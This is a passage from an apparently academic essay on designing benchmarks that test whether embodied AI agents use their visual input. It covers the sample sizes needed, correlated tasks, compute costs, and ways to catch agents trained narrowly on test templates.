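Using the same tasks in both conditions usually reduces the number a great deal, because only the tasks on which the results differ show which condition is better. If d is the share of such tasks, the approximate number becomes

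n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × d / 0.05²

If the text and image results differ on 20% of tasks (d = 20%), the designer needs about 630 tasks. When Lin compared ways of choosing video frames on 200 questions, the results differed on 17.5% to 27.5% of them. At those rates, the designer would need about 550 to 860 tasks. Text and image results may differ more often than results from two selections of frames. If the two results are unrelated, d is 50% and the formula gives 1,570 again.

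ALFWorld's 134 unseen games fall far short of this. Even with the same games in both conditions and d = 20%, a difference must be about 11 points to be detected 80% of the time. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) gives a lower limit for any comparison on shared tasks. Even if every disagreement favours the same agent, significance requires at least six disagreements, since six give p = 2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.03 and five give p ≈ 0.06. The smallest gap that can be significant on n tasks is therefore 6/n, which is 30 points for the 20 ALFRED tasks in Embodied Agent Arena.

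Small question sets can reverse a result. Lin found that one method scored 1.2 points higher than another on 900 questions. When Lin repeatedly drew 200 of these questions at random, the other method scored higher in about 36% of the draws.

Repeating each task reduces only part of the uncertainty. In a 198-question example from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), collecting ten answers to each question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Under the same assumptions, unlimited answers would lower it only to about 6.6 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. In an example from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 complete runs per agent for 80% power and 15 for 95%. Such runs can show that one agent is better on the tasks tested, but not that it would be better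 on new ones.

Tasks in the same kitchen are not fully independent, because an agent that misreads the kitchen's lighting may fail them all. The necessary number of tasks grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of tasks per kitchen and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten tasks per kitchen and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and 630 tasks become about 1,200. The effect varies greatly in practice. Miller found that allowing for it tripled the margin of error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, while Lin found almost no effect with three questions per video. For the mug task, more kitchens with fewer tasks in each would be the safer choice.

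A benchmark usually needs far fewer tasks to show that an agent needs its images than to rank similar agents. Agent A's visual gain of 69 points would be obvious with a few dozen tasks.

### Objections

The most practical objection is that these tests require many runs. The mug task needs runs with images, text, a painted-out crack and privileged state, plus relevant edits, irrelevant edits and repeats. Running all seven conditions on 630 tasks takes 4,410 attempts. But a designer could run the image condition on every task and the other six on a sample of 150, which takes 1,530 attempts. With 150 tasks, a gap of about 16 points between two conditions is detectable even if their results differ on half the tasks. Chen and Chen report that their full set of text tests takes 15 to 40 minutes per agent on one graphics processor. Simulated robots and larger models would need more computing time,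 so sampling would help them most.

People might also object that the tasks are artificial. Few kitchens have two mugs that differ only by a crack, and in real homes the position of an object is often predictable. A score on balanced tasks therefore poorly predicts how often a robot will succeed in someone's home. It measures whether the robot uses what it sees, much as an eye chart uses unrelated letters so that people can't guess the end of a word. Filtering can also distort an existing benchmark. Brown and colleagues' filters removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones, so the researchers released the filtered set as a separate test instead of a replacement. A benchmark for household robots could likewise report separate scores for a balanced set, to test grounding, and a natural set, to predict success in homes.

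These requirements could also penalize useful knowledge. An agent that looks for mugs in the cabinet next to the sink is behaving sensibly, but it gains nothing from this if the test hides mugs at random. The designer can avoid this problem by putting mugs in likely places in half the tasks and unlikely places in the other half. Knowledge of kitchens should then save steps in the first half. In the second half, an agent that also uses its camera should still succeed after a longer search, while one that relies only on its expectations should fail.

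The hardest objection to answer is that developers will train their agents to pass without perceiving more, which Chen and Chen warn could happen with their own tests. Training on questions from the same generator can have this effect. When Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions made with VSI-Bench's templates, its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so most of the improvement could have come from learning the templates.

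Training on well-balanced edits should be less of a problem. If the crack is equally likely to be on either mug and nothing else reveals it, an agent can pass only by detecting the crack. It then learns a visual skill, though perhaps not one that would help it notice a chipped plate. Singla and colleagues provide some evidence that such training can help more broadly. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on their image-dependent questions, and its accuracy also improved on a separate set of images from other sources.

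Designers can test for narrow learning by keeping some kinds of edit secret. If developers can train on cracked mugs, the hidden tests could use mugs with missing handles, stains inside or a name on the side. Asadi and colleagues argue for private or regularly updated benchmarks because public questions end up in training data. A simulator is easier to update than a fixed set of photographs because it can produce new kitchens for every evaluation. But new kitchens from the same generator may follow the same patterns, so designers would need to repeat the blind and scripted baselines each time.
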